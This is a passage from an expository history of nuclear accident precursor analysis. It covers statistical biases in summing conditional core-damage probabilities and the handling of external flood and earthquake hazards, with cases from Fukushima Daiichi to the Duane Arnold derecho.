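Minogue also had a preliminary estimate of 0.25 per 1,000 reactor-years, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, for the two years after Three Mile Island. This was one-eighteenth of the upper figure for 1969 to 1979. The estimate came from a draft that had not yet been peer reviewed.

The draft listed 56 precursors, about as many per reactor-year as before, but their scores were lower. Only eight reached 0.001, and the highest, for damaged heat exchangers at Brunswick Unit 1 in North Carolina, was about 0.016. The draft attributed some of the decrease to better backup feedwater systems. It also changed the calculation to give partial credit for "feed and bleed", in which the crew cools the core by pumping in water and letting it escape through a relief valve.

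Most of the drop came from the absence of any event as serious as the three largest of the 1970s. Without those three events, the earlier estimate would have been 0.7, about three times the new one. The new estimate covered only about 140 reactor-years, from some 70 reactors over two years. If events that serious had continued at the old rate of three in 432 reactor-years, there would still have been a 38 percent chance of none in 1980 and 1981. The low estimate is therefore weak evidence that reactors had become much safer.

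The short period also made the detailed results unstable. Loss-of-coolant accidents contributed about 5 percent of the estimated risk for boiling water reactors in the 1970s, excluding the Browns Ferry fire. For 1980 and 1981 the figure was 95 percent, because the event at Brunswick was the only one at a boiling water reactor to reach 1 in 1,000.

On June 28, 1980, operators at Browns Ferry tried to shut down a reactor, but some of its control rods failed to go in fully. The draft scored this event at only about 3 in 10,000, mainly because the rods had worked properly fairly recently. Minogue still considered the event an important warning about the shutdown system and wanted the final report to examine it further.

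The final sequel to Minarick and Kukielka's report, by Cottrell, Minarick and three colleagues, came out in July 1984. In the foreword, Bernero wrote that the frequency appeared to be lower than in 1969–1979, but warned readers to treat the data with great caution because severe events were so rare. He called 1980 and 1981 a transitional period because plants were still making the changes the NRC had ordered after Three Mile Island. Norman Rasmussen, who had directed WASH-1400, was one of three outside experts on the project's review team, and all three essentially agreed with the report. Bernero expected the methods to change again after the reviews and planned to have the 1969–1981 data reanalysed once the methods were final.

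## Statistical errors in adding up conditional probabilities

Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues used the same method as the 1982 study. Their final estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and they warned that it was biased. A method is biased if its results would be too high or too low on average over many records of the same length from the same plants. Adding up CCDPs can produce a biased total even when every CCDP is correct.

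### The estimator and its assumptions

If k initiating events occur in T reactor-years, the formula is:

estimated frequency = (CCDP₁ + CCDP₂ + … + CCDPₖ) / T

In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) derive the sum of conditional probabilities from the expected number of accidents. For each possible path to core damage, they multiply the chance that its starting condition occurs by the chance that this condition then leads to core damage, and add the results. Nobody knows the chance of every starting condition, so they use the operating record instead, counting a condition as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. This gives the right total on average, because a condition with a 1 in 10 chance of occurring will appear in a tenth of all records.

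The result is unbiased under two assumptions. The CCDPs must be right, and each path must belong to only one kind of starting condition.

The failure rate for backup feedwater shows how uncertain the conditional core-damage probabilities were. In 1982 Oak Ridge estimated that the system failed 1.1 times in 1,000 demands. Two years later Cottrell and colleagues gave more credit for repairs, counted 2.14 effective failures in 7,862 demands, and estimated 0.27 in 1,000. Seven of the eight failures behind the two figures were the same.

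Monthly tests are another source of error. If a pump breaks at a random moment, it has been broken for half a month on average when a test finds it. One failure in 100 tests therefore means the pump is broken about 0.5 percent of the time, but the analysts used 1 percent. Cottrell and colleagues accepted that this could double the estimated failure rate of each system. They expected the real effect to be smaller, because their rates left out other periods when equipment was unavailable.

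The scoring rule breaks the second assumption. Analysts raise the score of a power loss if a diesel generator also failed. "Power loss" and "power loss with a failed diesel generator" are then two starting conditions for the same accident.

### One accident counted four times

The invented plant, with its two independent safeguards, has a true core damage frequency of 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ per year from losses of outside power. Suppose that the diesel generators and the steam-driven pump both have to start in every power loss, so that analysts can see whether each one worked. Scoring every power loss then gives a different answer:

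| Diesel generators | Steam-driven pump | Share of power losses | Score | Contribution per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Works | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.98 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fail | Works | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Work | Fails | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fail | Fails | 0.0001 | 1 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | | 1 | | 3.96 × 10⁻⁵ |

Each row alone comes to roughly the true frequency, so the total is almost four times too high.

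Adding up conditional probabilities nearly doubles the estimated failure probability of a safeguard that rarely fails. If a safeguard has failure probability p, analysts enter 1 for each event in which it fails and p for each event in which it works. The average entry is p × 1 + (1 − p) × p = p(2 − p), which is nearly 2p when p is small. Cottrell and colleagues made the same argument with counts. If a safeguard fails 10 times in 1,000 initiating events, the event trees contain those 10 failures plus 990 × 0.01 = 9.9 hypothetical ones.

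With n independent safeguards, each with failure probability p, the total is too high by a factor of (2 − p)ⁿ, or nearly 2ⁿ when p is small. At p = 0.01 the factor is 7.9 for three safeguards and 15.7 for four. These are worst-case figures, because they apply only when every safeguard is called on in every event. If the pump is started only after the diesels have failed, the other events don't show whether it would have worked. The invented plant's total is then 2.98 × 10⁻⁵, and for n safeguards called on in sequence the factor is about n + 1.

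A minimum score removes part of the excess. A minimum of 1 in 1,000 would delete the first row of the table and leave a total of 2.98 × 10⁻⁵. A minimum above 1 in 100 would also delete the next two rows. The total would then be correct, but it would be an ordinary count of accidents that includes no precursors.

In practice the threshold has had less effect on the total, because a few high scores make up most of it. Sattison reports that the program first applied a minimum of 1 in a million to the events of 1987, and 30 of that year's 63 events fell below it. Together those 30 can have added at most 0.00003, while the ten highest scores, all between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, added at least 0.001. The stricter threshold for initiating events matters more because it excludes simple losses of feedwater, which Cottrell and colleagues had calculated to contribute 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of their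 estimate.

Adding the scores of degraded conditions would count the same accident yet again. If the diesels fail 1 time in 100 because they are broken for 1 percent of the year, scoring those periods adds about 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and scoring the periods with a broken pump adds about the same amount.

### Failures with a shared cause

The excess is largest when safeguards fail independently. Suppose instead that poor maintenance at one plant in ten makes each of its two safeguards fail 1 time in 10, while the safeguards at the other nine plants never fail. Each safeguard's industry average failure rate is still 1 in 100, but the average chance of losing both is now 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, ten times the 0.0001 for independent failures.

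| | Same independent failure rates at every plant | One badly maintained plant in ten |
|---|---|---|
| True frequency per year | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Ordinary event tree with average failure rates | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Sum of scores | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

The ordinary event tree is exactly right in the first case and ten times too low in the second. The sum of scores is four times too high in the first case but only 28 percent too high in the second, because the record includes the combined failures at the badly maintained plant. How much to correct the sum therefore depends on whether failures that occurred together were related.

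Cottrell and colleagues tried two corrections that treat this question differently. In one, they put their failure rates into the standard event trees and ignored the combinations that had actually occurred. This lowered the estimate by a factor of 3.7, from 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. The new estimate is slightly below the WASH-1400 figure for core melt, so this correction would remove the conflict for those two years.

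But it assumes all the failures were independent and leaves out accidents that the standard trees did not cover. Precursors to such accidents had contributed 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, more than a third of the original estimate. At Millstone Unit 2 in Connecticut, for example, a direct-current power supply failed in January 1981 and a diesel generator then tripped. When Cottrell and colleagues compared only the events that fitted the standard trees, the excess was a factor of 2.4.

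For the other correction, they examined eight initiating events with additional failures and judged how closely the failures in each event were related. If they thought a failure was unrelated, they replaced its probability with the industry average. Five of the eight show the range of results:

| Event | Original score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| Millstone 2: lost a direct-current supply and a diesel | 0.0051 | 0.0051 |
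| Crystal River 3: lost power to instruments | 0.0050 | 0.00047 |
| Davis-Besse: lost a vital electrical circuit | 0.0017 | 0.00014 |
| Arkansas 2: lost outside power; vapour formed in the backup feedwater pumps | 0.00060 | 0.000016 |
| Crystal River 3: lost outside power; one diesel did not start | 0.00037 | 0.000021 |

This reduced the estimate by a factor of 1.5, to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, which the team considered reasonable. More than 60 percent of the reduction came from the loss of instrument power at Crystal River. The team had classed the failures there as "possibly related", and for such failures it used the geometric mean of the probabilities for a failed and a working system. If only one branch of the event tree was affected, an arithmetic mean would have kept about half of the original score instead of a tenth.

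### Corrected and Bayesian estimators

Cooke and Goossens (1990), Bier (1993) and Abramson (1994) published methods intended to avoid double counting while still using the evidence from near misses. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a 1998 paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares all three with the simple sum, using US precursors from 1990 to 1993. Real data can show how far the methods disagree but not which is most accurate, because nobody knows the true frequency. The paper's conclusions about bias are therefore theoretical.

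A simulation avoids this problem, because the researcher chooses the true frequency in advance and can measure each method's error. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, tested several precursor methods in this way. The invented plant with independent safeguards is simple enough to test without a computer. For records of 100 reactor-years, the results are:

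| Method | Average estimate per year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Count accidents only | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Add up the scores | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Count power losses and multiply by 0.0001 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The standard deviation measures how widely the estimates scatter from one record to another. Adding up scores does not reduce this scatter compared with counting accidents. It cannot do so if an actual accident scores 1, because the accidents cause as much scatter as they do in a count and the near misses add a little more. The sum is still more useful in a record without accidents, where a count gives zero.

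Wheatley and colleagues also object to scoring Three Mile Island at 1, and a lower score would reduce both the bias and the scatter. The last row of the table shows how much the estimate can improve when every event gets the score of its initiating event alone. But this method depends entirely on the figure of 0.0001, and at the badly maintained plants it would be as wrong as the ordinary event tree.

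Bayesian methods start from a prior belief about a frequency and update it with evidence. Lewis (1984), in *Precursors in Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*, split the chance of a core melt into the chance of a precursor and the chance that the remaining safeguards then fail. Lewis's prior was a simplified version of the WASH-1400 estimates. Updating it with the number of precursors and the absence of any core melt lowered the core-melt estimate by a factor of 2 to 4.

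An example with invented numbers shows how a lack of accidents can have this effect. Suppose an analyst expects the remaining safeguards to fail 1 time in 100, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from 100 trials with one failure. After 100 precursors without an accident, the estimate becomes 1 in 200. After 300, it is 1 in 400. One core melt among the first 100 precursors would have left the estimate at 1 in 100, so the result is very sensitive to a single accident. Lewis's count of zero accidents was wrong because it left out Three Mile Island.

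*The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program* (Johnson and Rasmuson, 1996) also showed that the sum of conditional probabilities overestimates the accident rate, and proposed a Bayesian method that uses successes as well as failures. Such a method can avoid double counting by using each success or failure only once, to update a failure rate, and then multiplying the updated rates.

Johnson and Rasmuson also suggested measuring how close an industry came to an accident by calculating, after the fact, the probability of at least one core-damage accident in a given period. For example, at a rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, the probability over the roughly 136 reactor-years of 1980 and 1981 would be 2 percent.

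Bayesian methods still need an assumption about shared causes. A pump's failure rate in tests is evidence about its failure rate in an accident, but the two rates usually differ, so analysts must decide in advance how closely they are linked. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) models this link with copulas, functions that combine separate probability distributions and set how strongly they depend on one another. The stronger the assumed link, the more a run of good tests lowers the expected failure rate in an accident. Because there are few accidents to learn from, analysts must choose the strength of the link largely by judgement.

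### Errors that make the estimate too low

The sum leaves out events that analysts miss. Cottrell and colleagues rechecked a random 10 percent of the 1981 reports and found no additional precursors. They concluded that they had found at least 81 percent of the relevant events and did not raise their estimate to allow for any they had missed.

They also left out faults that could have disabled a system but had not yet done so. For example, staff at Surry Unit 2 in Virginia found water in a fuel tank that supplied the emergency diesels, and mussels at Pilgrim had damaged heat exchangers in a way that could have stopped the cooling of both sets of safety equipment.

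In May 1980, staff at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska found that leaking reactor water had corroded several steel studs on the reactor coolant pumps. If enough studs had failed, the plant could have had a large loss-of-coolant accident. The team left this event out partly because it could not estimate the probability of such a break. The same kind of corrosion produced the cavity at Davis-Besse in 2002.

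A path to core damage also adds nothing to the estimate if its first step is too rare to appear in the record. Suppose one kind of initiating event occurs once in 10,000 reactor-years and leads to core damage 1 time in 10. It adds 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ to the true frequency, as much as all the power losses at the invented plant, yet a record of 100 reactor-years has a 99 percent chance of not containing one. The method is still unbiased in the statistical sense, because the remaining 1 percent of records give far too high a figure, but an estimate from a single record will almost certainly be too low.

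Even for events on the list, the models can miss ways for safeguards to fail together. Cottrell and colleagues describe a plant that needs two safety functions, A and B, each with two trains. Each train of A works only with the same-numbered train of B. Losing the first train of A and the second train of B therefore leaves the plant unprotected, although each function still has a working train. If each train fails independently 1 time in 100, the true chance of losing protection is about 4 in 10,000. The study's method counted only the loss of both trains of the same function, which gives 2 in 10,000.

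Better models have not removed such gaps. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's risk models did not capture 30 percent of the non-negligible US precursors between 2000 and 2010. Analysts can add a missing sequence to the model once an event has revealed it, but the CCDP of another event will still be too low if that event could have led to core damage in a way that nobody has noticed.

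### Plants that change after each event

Dividing by T gives a meaningful average for the past, but it describes future risk only if the rate stays constant. According to Basin and colleagues, the 1982 study treated precursors as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently and at a constant rate. The study's tests found no conclusive evidence for or against this assumption. Basin's team doubted it because machines tend to fail more often when they are new or worn out. If so, an average rate would be too high for plants in mid-life and possibly too low for new and old ones.

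Operators also repair what went wrong. Suppose that a group of reactors has 20 hidden defects, each with a 2 percent chance per year of causing a serious event, and that operators permanently fix each defect after its first event. After 50 years, about 12.6 defects have caused an event and 7.4 remain. Different ways of reading the record give very different forecasts:

| Method | Expected serious events per year |
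|---|---|
| Average over all 50 years | 0.25 |
| Average over the last 10 years | 0.16 |
| Leave out every event whose cause operators have fixed | 0 |
| True rate from now on | 0.15 |

The full average is too high by about 70 percent. Leaving out the fixed events, as Minogue did with the three largest of the 1970s, is much worse. An estimate based on the last ten years is nearly right on average, but those years contain only one or two events, so any single estimate could be far off.

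Cottrell and colleagues faced the same trade-off with their failure rates. The data for 1980 and 1981 were too sparse to show a trend in any single rate, so the team combined them with the data for 1969 to 1979. Pressurized water reactors had consistently fewer failures and initiating events in 1980 and 1981 than the earlier data predicted, so the combined rates for these plants were probably too high. Boiling water reactors showed no such decline. Two of their most reliable functions, emergency shutdown and long-term cooling, had not failed before 1980 but failed during 1980–81. The team warned that if ageing had contributed, the combined rate would be too low.

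### A sum that depends on a few events

The failures at Millstone and the loss of instrument power at Crystal River together made up about 56 percent of the total for the 30 initiating events that Cottrell and colleagues scored for 1980 and 1981. If either event had not happened, the contribution from scored events would have been more than a quarter lower.

Wheatley and colleagues suggest calculating this uncertainty by treating the number of precursors as a Poisson variable and each score as an independent draw from a distribution. The standard error of the estimate is then approximately the square root of the sum of the squared scores, divided by T. For the 30 events, this gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ ± 0.6 × 10⁻⁴, before any correction for double counting. Squaring gives the largest scores even more weight, so these 30 events provide about as much statistical information as five events of equal size.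 For the 1982 study, where a single accident scored 1, the standard error is nearly 60 percent of the estimate.

This calculation covers only the scores in the record, and a short record usually contains none of the rare events that contribute most to the long-run average. Over 100 reactor-years, the hypothetical plant with independent safeguards has an 82 percent chance of never having a safeguard fail during a power loss. If none fails, the sum of scores is close to the true value of 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, even though the method is biased by a factor of four. If one safeguard fails once, the estimate jumps to about 11 × 10⁻⁵. A low total over a few years is therefore poor evidence that the bias is small or that the plants have improved.

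### Effects on the ranking of events

Most of these errors arise when analysts add up scores or divide by operating time, so they do not change the order of the events. At the invented plant, the score of 0.01 for a power loss with failed diesels is still a valid measure of how close the plant came to core damage, even though adding it to the other scores counts the same accident twice. Changing rates and a few dominant scores do not affect the order either, and missed events only leave gaps in the list. Modarres, Martz and Kaminskiy (1996) reviewed the program's methods in *The Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis* and found the program useful, but wanted more care in interpreting its results.

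Correcting the scores for double counting can make the ranking worse. The loss of outside power at Arkansas 2 ranked ninth among the 58 precursors of 1980 and 1981, but its revised score would have dropped it to nearly thirtieth. The plant had lost both its outside power and its backup feedwater pumps, so the original score is the better measure of the danger at the time. If the pump trouble was a coincidence, the revised score is better for estimating how often accidents happen.

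Ranking by CCDP can also hide serious failures found when nobody needed the equipment. Cottrell and colleagues therefore ranked the events a second way, by how much the estimated accident frequency changed when they left each one out. For example, if all the backup feedwater pumps fail in a test, the failure may score low because it was brief. But it still raises the estimated failure rate of backup feedwater, which raises the score of every event in which that system was the main remaining protection.

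Errors in the conditional probabilities distort the ranking of events as well as the total, because they affect some events much more than others. These errors include missing accident paths, unrecognised shared causes and wrong estimates of what a crew could repair. When INPO rescored the significant precursors of the 1970s, the event Oak Ridge had ranked ninth fell to 42nd, with a score about a thousand times lower, and the event ranked 44th rose almost to the top.

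## Floods and earthquakes before and after Fukushima

Many of the accident paths that event reports miss begin with an external hazard, a threat from outside the plant's systems such as an earthquake, a flood or a high wind. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Floods and earthquakes had already damaged safety equipment at several other plants, so the accident is a good test of how much analysts can learn about such hazards from precursors.

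### Why small floods give little warning

Partial failures are usually much more common than accidents, but floods often cause no partial failures to count. Water that stops just below a plant's doors damages nothing, so the operator has nothing to report. If the water rises slightly higher, it can ruin the pumps, generators and switchboards in a basement at once.

Suppose the invented plant stands behind a 6-metre sea wall. The sea rises above the wall once in 1,000 years, and when it does, it cuts outside power and destroys the diesel generators and the steam-driven pump. These floods add 1 in 1,000 per year to the core damage frequency, a hundred times as much as ordinary losses of outside power. A record of 100 reactor-years has a 90 percent chance of containing no such flood. The sea may reach 4 or 5 metres several times in that period, but those events cause no failures and get no score.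 An analyst who relied on the record would probably miss 99 percent of the plant's risk.

To estimate that risk, analysts have to work out how often the sea rises above 6 metres. The evidence comes from tide gauges, old chronicles and geology, which licensee event reports do not cover.

### External hazards in the NRC's models

NRC analysts have always been able to estimate the core-damage risk from a storm or earthquake that shut a reactor down. They could also do so for a fault that mattered only in one kind of hazard, such as a damaged fire barrier. But for most degraded conditions they considered only initiating events that began inside the plant or on the grid, because the models for most plants included no others.

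This omission can matter even when the hazard is rare. If the invented plant's diesels are broken for a year, the ΔCDP from ordinary power losses is about 1 in 1,000. Suppose an earthquake cuts outside power once in 1,000 years and the steam-driven pump fails in half of those earthquakes. This adds 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 to the ΔCDP, raising it by half, even though such earthquakes are a hundred times rarer than ordinary power losses.

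The NRC added other hazards slowly:

| Date | Hazards in the NRC's plant models |
|---|---|
| October 2013 | 19 of 80 models included hazards such as fires, floods and earthquakes |
| 2015 | 22 of 75 models included internal fires and external hazards |
| December 2017 | All models included earthquakes |
| 2020 | All models included high winds |
| 2024 | Most models still lacked fires or floods that start inside the plant |

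The 2013 figures come from *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (Sheron 2013), a report to the NRC's commissioners two and a half years after Fukushima. The 22 models of 2015 covered 28 of the 99 reactors then operating, according to the NRC's *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*. Eighteen of the models relied on assessments that operators had made after the NRC requested plant-by-plant studies of external hazards, and on other easily obtained information. Budget limits had slowed the work.

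Since 2018, analysts have included earthquakes in the score of every degraded condition. The NRC describes no similar step for river floods, storm surges or tsunamis. Analysts at first reported the earthquake risk separately, to keep the results comparable with older ones, but they now add all the modelled hazards into one ΔCDP. The NRC warns that its models of these hazards are probably less mature than its models of internal faults. If a plant's model lacks a hazard, the analyst judges whether that hazard could push the score over the threshold, sometimes using operators' studies from the mid-1990s.

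### The Fukushima Daiichi accident

Three of Fukushima Daiichi's six reactors were running when a magnitude 9 earthquake struck at 2:46 pm. They shut down automatically. The earthquake cut all outside power, and the diesel generators started as designed and ran for about fifty minutes. Analysts would normally assign a fairly low probability of core damage to a loss of outside power with working generators.

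Then a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the plant. The ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level, and the owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had planned for a tsunami of about 6 metres. The water wrecked the seawater pumps that carried heat away and flooded basements that held generators, switchboards and batteries. Only one of the plant's 13 diesel generators could still supply power. If 12 generators each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, all 12 would fail together once in 10²⁴ trials on average.

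Three generators did not flood and, because they were air-cooled, did not need the seawater pumps. Two of them were still useless because the water had reached their switchboards. The third, at Unit 6, stood on higher ground and had a working switchboard, and the crew used it to keep Units 5 and 6 safe.

Unit 1 immediately lost almost all cooling, and its core began to melt that evening. Steam-driven pumps kept Unit 3 cool until early on March 13 and Unit 2 until March 14, and both cores melted after the pumps stopped. These pumps were the last safeguard in the event tree. They ran much longer than their designers had expected, but the tsunami had left few ways to restore power before the pumps failed.

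At Fukushima Daini, a sister plant about 12 kilometres to the south, the same tsunami flooded most of the seawater pumps, but one outside power line survived. Staff laid about 9 kilometres of temporary cable to replacement motors and brought all four reactors to a safe shutdown.

### Japanese use of precursor analysis

Japanese researchers knew the American method years before the accident. *Quantitative Risk Trends Deriving from PSA-based Event Analyses* (Watanabe, 2004), published in a Japanese journal, analysed the results of the NRC's program. The paper is not evidence that anyone in Japan routinely scored Japanese events. If a Japanese list of CCDPs existed before 2011, it was not widely known, and there is no sign that it affected the flood defences at Fukushima Daiichi.

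### Four earlier warnings

On October 30, 1991, a corroded pipe at Fukushima Daiichi leaked seawater into the basement of Unit 1's turbine building. The water disabled one of the unit's two emergency generators, and the operators shut the reactor down. TEPCO later fitted doors to keep leaks out of the generator rooms. After the 2011 accident, an engineer who had worked at the plant told Japanese reporters that he had warned his superiors that a tsunami could damage the generators.

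No CCDP for the leak seems to have been published, but it might well have been low. Suppose that the invented plant has two diesel generators, each failing 2 times in 100, and that one failure in ten has a shared cause. A leak disables one generator for a week. If the analyst treats the leak as an isolated fault, the ΔCDP is about 0.3 in a million, which is too low for a precursor. Allowing for a shared cause raises it to about 2 in a million. Even the higher figure would put the leak near the bottom of the list, and it would not measure how often the sea might flood the whole basement.

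A storm flooded several safety systems at the Le Blayais plant in south-west France on December 27, 1999. Wind and waves drove water from the Gironde estuary over the plant's dykes. The water flooded the low-pressure injection pumps at Units 1 and 2, along with the pumps that spray water inside the containment building. Unit 1 also lost one of its two sets of cooling-water pumps. The storm had also cut part of the plant's outside power, and diesel generators had to start at two reactors, but the crew kept all the cores cool.

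This was a much milder case of the kind of common-cause failure that disabled Fukushima Daiichi. The plant's operator, Électricité de France (EDF), raised the dykes. According to the French nuclear regulator ASNR, EDF also reassessed the flood risk at its other plants, using a revised method that covered heavy rain, rising groundwater and burst tanks as well as high rivers and seas. EDF finished the review in 2007. Risk analysts in other countries were slower to recognise the flood's importance.

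The tsunami of December 26, 2004, reached the Madras plant at Kalpakkam in India. Water rose through the intake tunnel and flooded pumps in the seawater pump house. Operators shut down the one reactor that was running. The main buildings stood above the water and kept their electricity supply, so the operators could still cool the core. The International Atomic Energy Agency held a workshop on flood hazards at Kalpakkam the following year, and India set up a tsunami warning system.

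The next warning came on July 16, 2007, when an earthquake struck near TEPCO's own Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, which has seven reactors. The shaking at the base of Unit 1 was about two and a half times as strong as the plant's designers had allowed for. A transformer caught fire, and a broken fire-fighting pipe let water into a basement. The running reactors shut down safely, and the main safety systems remained usable.

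TEPCO responded by building an earthquake-resistant emergency centre at Fukushima Daiichi and stationing fire engines there. The crew depended on both in March 2011, when the fire engines pumped water into the damaged reactors. But TEPCO had prepared mainly for another earthquake and fire, and it left the generators and switchboards in basements that a tsunami could flood.

None of these last three events has a widely known CCDP either. Le Blayais would probably have scored well above an ordinary power loss, because the water disabled redundant pumps. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa might have scored fairly low, because most of the safety equipment survived. Its most important lesson was that experts had badly underestimated the possible shaking, and a CCDP does not measure such errors.

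### The earthquake at North Anna

The earthquake near the North Anna plant in Virginia on August 23, 2011, shows how the NRC scores an external hazard that has already struck. The magnitude 5.8 earthquake was centred about 11 miles (18 kilometres) from the plant and was the first to exceed the design earthquake of an operating American reactor. Both reactors shut down and lost outside power for about nine hours. One of Unit 2's diesel generators leaked coolant, and operators had to stop it after 49 minutes. They connected a spare generator 38 minutes later.

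In *North Anna Power Station, Unit Nos. 1 and 2*, Sreenivas (2013) sent the plant's owner the final scores, which were 2 in 10,000 for Unit 1 and 4 in 100,000 for Unit 2. Unit 1 scored higher, even though the broken generator was at Unit 2, because the analysts assumed that the spare generator could help only Unit 2, as it did on the day. Unit 1's steam-driven feedwater pump was also being tested when the earthquake struck, and staff took about 33 minutes to get it ready. If the model assigns the spare generator to Unit 1 instead, Unit 2 scores higher, at 1.6 in 10,000 compared with 1.7 in 100,000 for Unit 1.

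The analysts treated the event as an ordinary loss of power caused by a fault in the plant's switchyard. They then added the chance that shaking of this strength would break important equipment. The battery chargers were the most likely to fail, each with a probability of about 8 in 10,000. Including the chance of all such damage changed the scores by only about 1 percent.

The analysts allowed for the possibility that the pumps could have failed, but took the strength of the earthquake as given. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the simulation had let the size of the corroded cavity vary. Taking the strength as given is reasonable for a CCDP, but it gives a flood that stops 10 centimetres below a row of switchboards the same score as one that stops 3 metres below, as long as both do the same damage.

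### The flood finding at Fort Calhoun

In 2010, a year before Fukushima, NRC inspectors found a serious flood risk during a routine inspection of Fort Calhoun, a nuclear plant beside the Missouri River in Nebraska. According to its licensing documents, the plant was protected against a flood of 1,014 feet above sea level, but the inspectors found that it was not. Beyond Nuclear's *Lochbaum lauds NRC for standing strong* quotes the agency's warning that water could enter the auxiliary building at a flood level of 1,010 feet or lower, short out the power and submerge pumps. Core damage could follow within 15 to 18 hours.

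The NRC and the plant's owner disagreed about how likely the crew was to prevent it. Lochbaum (2011), in *The NRC In Action*, gives both sets of figures:

| Flood level | Chance of core damage, NRC | Chance of core damage, owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1,010 to 1,010.8 feet | 100% | 19% |
| 1,010.8 to 1,014 feet | 100% | 23.9% |

The NRC rated the finding Yellow (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000). If a flood above 1,010 feet was certain to cause core damage and the exposure time was one year, that rating implies that such a flood occurs about once in 10,000 to 100,000 years. The owner's percentages would have cut the score to about a fifth or a quarter, moving a result in the lower half of the Yellow range to White. The score depended just as much on the flood frequency, which no operating event at the plant could have provided.

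Estimates of flood frequency can also leave out whole causes of flooding. An NRC review found that several plants' safety documents had ruled out floods from dam failures with little detailed analysis, and that the documents for Fort Calhoun and the nearby Cooper plant called such floods "not credible". The NRC's *Issue 204 Flooding Nuclear Power Plant Sites Following Upstream Dam Failures* highlighted Fort Calhoun and Oconee because inspectors had found significant faults in the flood protection at both.

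Fort Calhoun's staff bought more portable pumps, made flood barriers that reached 1,014 feet and checked their sandbagging equipment. In June 2011 the Missouri surrounded the plant and rose to about 1,007 feet, about 3 feet below the level at which the NRC had expected core damage. The reactor had been shut down for refuelling since April. *Flood alert lifted at Fort Calhoun* (World Nuclear News, 2011) reports that the alert lasted 84 days. Lochbaum, who often criticised the NRC on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists, praised the inspectors but did not claim that they had prevented an accident.

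### Whether precursor analysis would have caught the danger

The best argument that a precursor program could have helped at Fukushima Daiichi is that the necessary changes did not depend on an exact probability. Seawater had disabled a generator in the basement during the 1991 leak. A single flood had disabled several systems at Le Blayais, and a tsunami had flooded the plant's pumps at Kalpakkam. An analyst who studied these events together might have asked what would happen if water entered all the basements at once. Watertight doors, or a few generators and switchboards on higher ground, would have cost far less than the accident.

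But an analyst would have needed to look beyond the scores. The leak would probably have ranked low, and the two floods were in other countries, and the NRC's program does not score foreign events either. In the United States, the program had run for more than thirty years by 2011, yet most of the NRC's models still left out floods and earthquakes. Inspectors found the problem at Fort Calhoun by comparing the plant with its own documents. After Fukushima, the NRC ordered every American plant to prepare for external events worse than its designers had assumed.

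The most direct warnings came from geology and tsunami modelling, which precursor analysis does not use. In 2002 a Japanese government committee estimated a 20 percent chance that a large tsunami-producing earthquake would occur somewhere along the Japan Trench within 30 years, and about a 6 percent chance for any particular stretch, such as the one off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used this assessment to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. Geologists had also found sand far inland on the plains to the north, left by a tsunami in 869.

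A 6 percent chance over 30 years is about 1 in 500 per year. If such a tsunami was almost certain to cause core damage, the NRC's method for degraded conditions would have given a ΔCDP of about 2 in 1,000 for a year, enough for a significant precursor. Nearly all the information in that score would have come from the geologists. The operating events could only have supported the assumption that a flooded plant would lose its safeguards.

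TEPCO did not think the 2002 assessment justified building new defences, and asked a committee of civil engineers to study the question. Whether this was negligent is still disputed. Japanese courts acquitted the company's former executives of criminal negligence, partly because judges doubted that the assessment was reliable enough, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2025. A precursor program would not have settled that disagreement, because its analysts would have needed the same disputed frequency.

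The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, but its owner, a different company, had taken historical tsunamis into account and built it nearly 15 metres above sea level. The tsunami there reached about 13 metres, and all three reactors shut down safely.

### The windstorm at Duane Arnold

The clearest American examples since then have been storms. The NRC attributes five of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 to natural phenomena, most often hurricanes and high winds. One of the five was among the most dangerous precursors of the decade.

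On August 10, 2020, a derecho, a long-lived line of violent thunderstorms, hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa with gusts of probably close to 130 miles (210 kilometres) per hour. Hunter (2021), in *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*, calculated a CCDP of 8 in 10,000. The wind damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources. Two diesel generators kept the safety equipment running for about 25 hours, but they needed cooling water from the river, which the storm had filled with debris. About ten hours in, a clogged strainer reduced the flow to one generator, and operators bypassed the strainer. The other generator's strainer was also clogging but did not reach its limit.

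Debris from a shared source could have stopped both generators. Hunter assumed that about one clogging event in eight would affect both strainers, and that the crew would fail to open a bypass 1 time in 1,000. The original model did not include a bypass. The accident path that contributed most to the score, about 35 percent, was one in which both generators failed and so did both steam-driven systems that could inject water into the reactor at high pressure.

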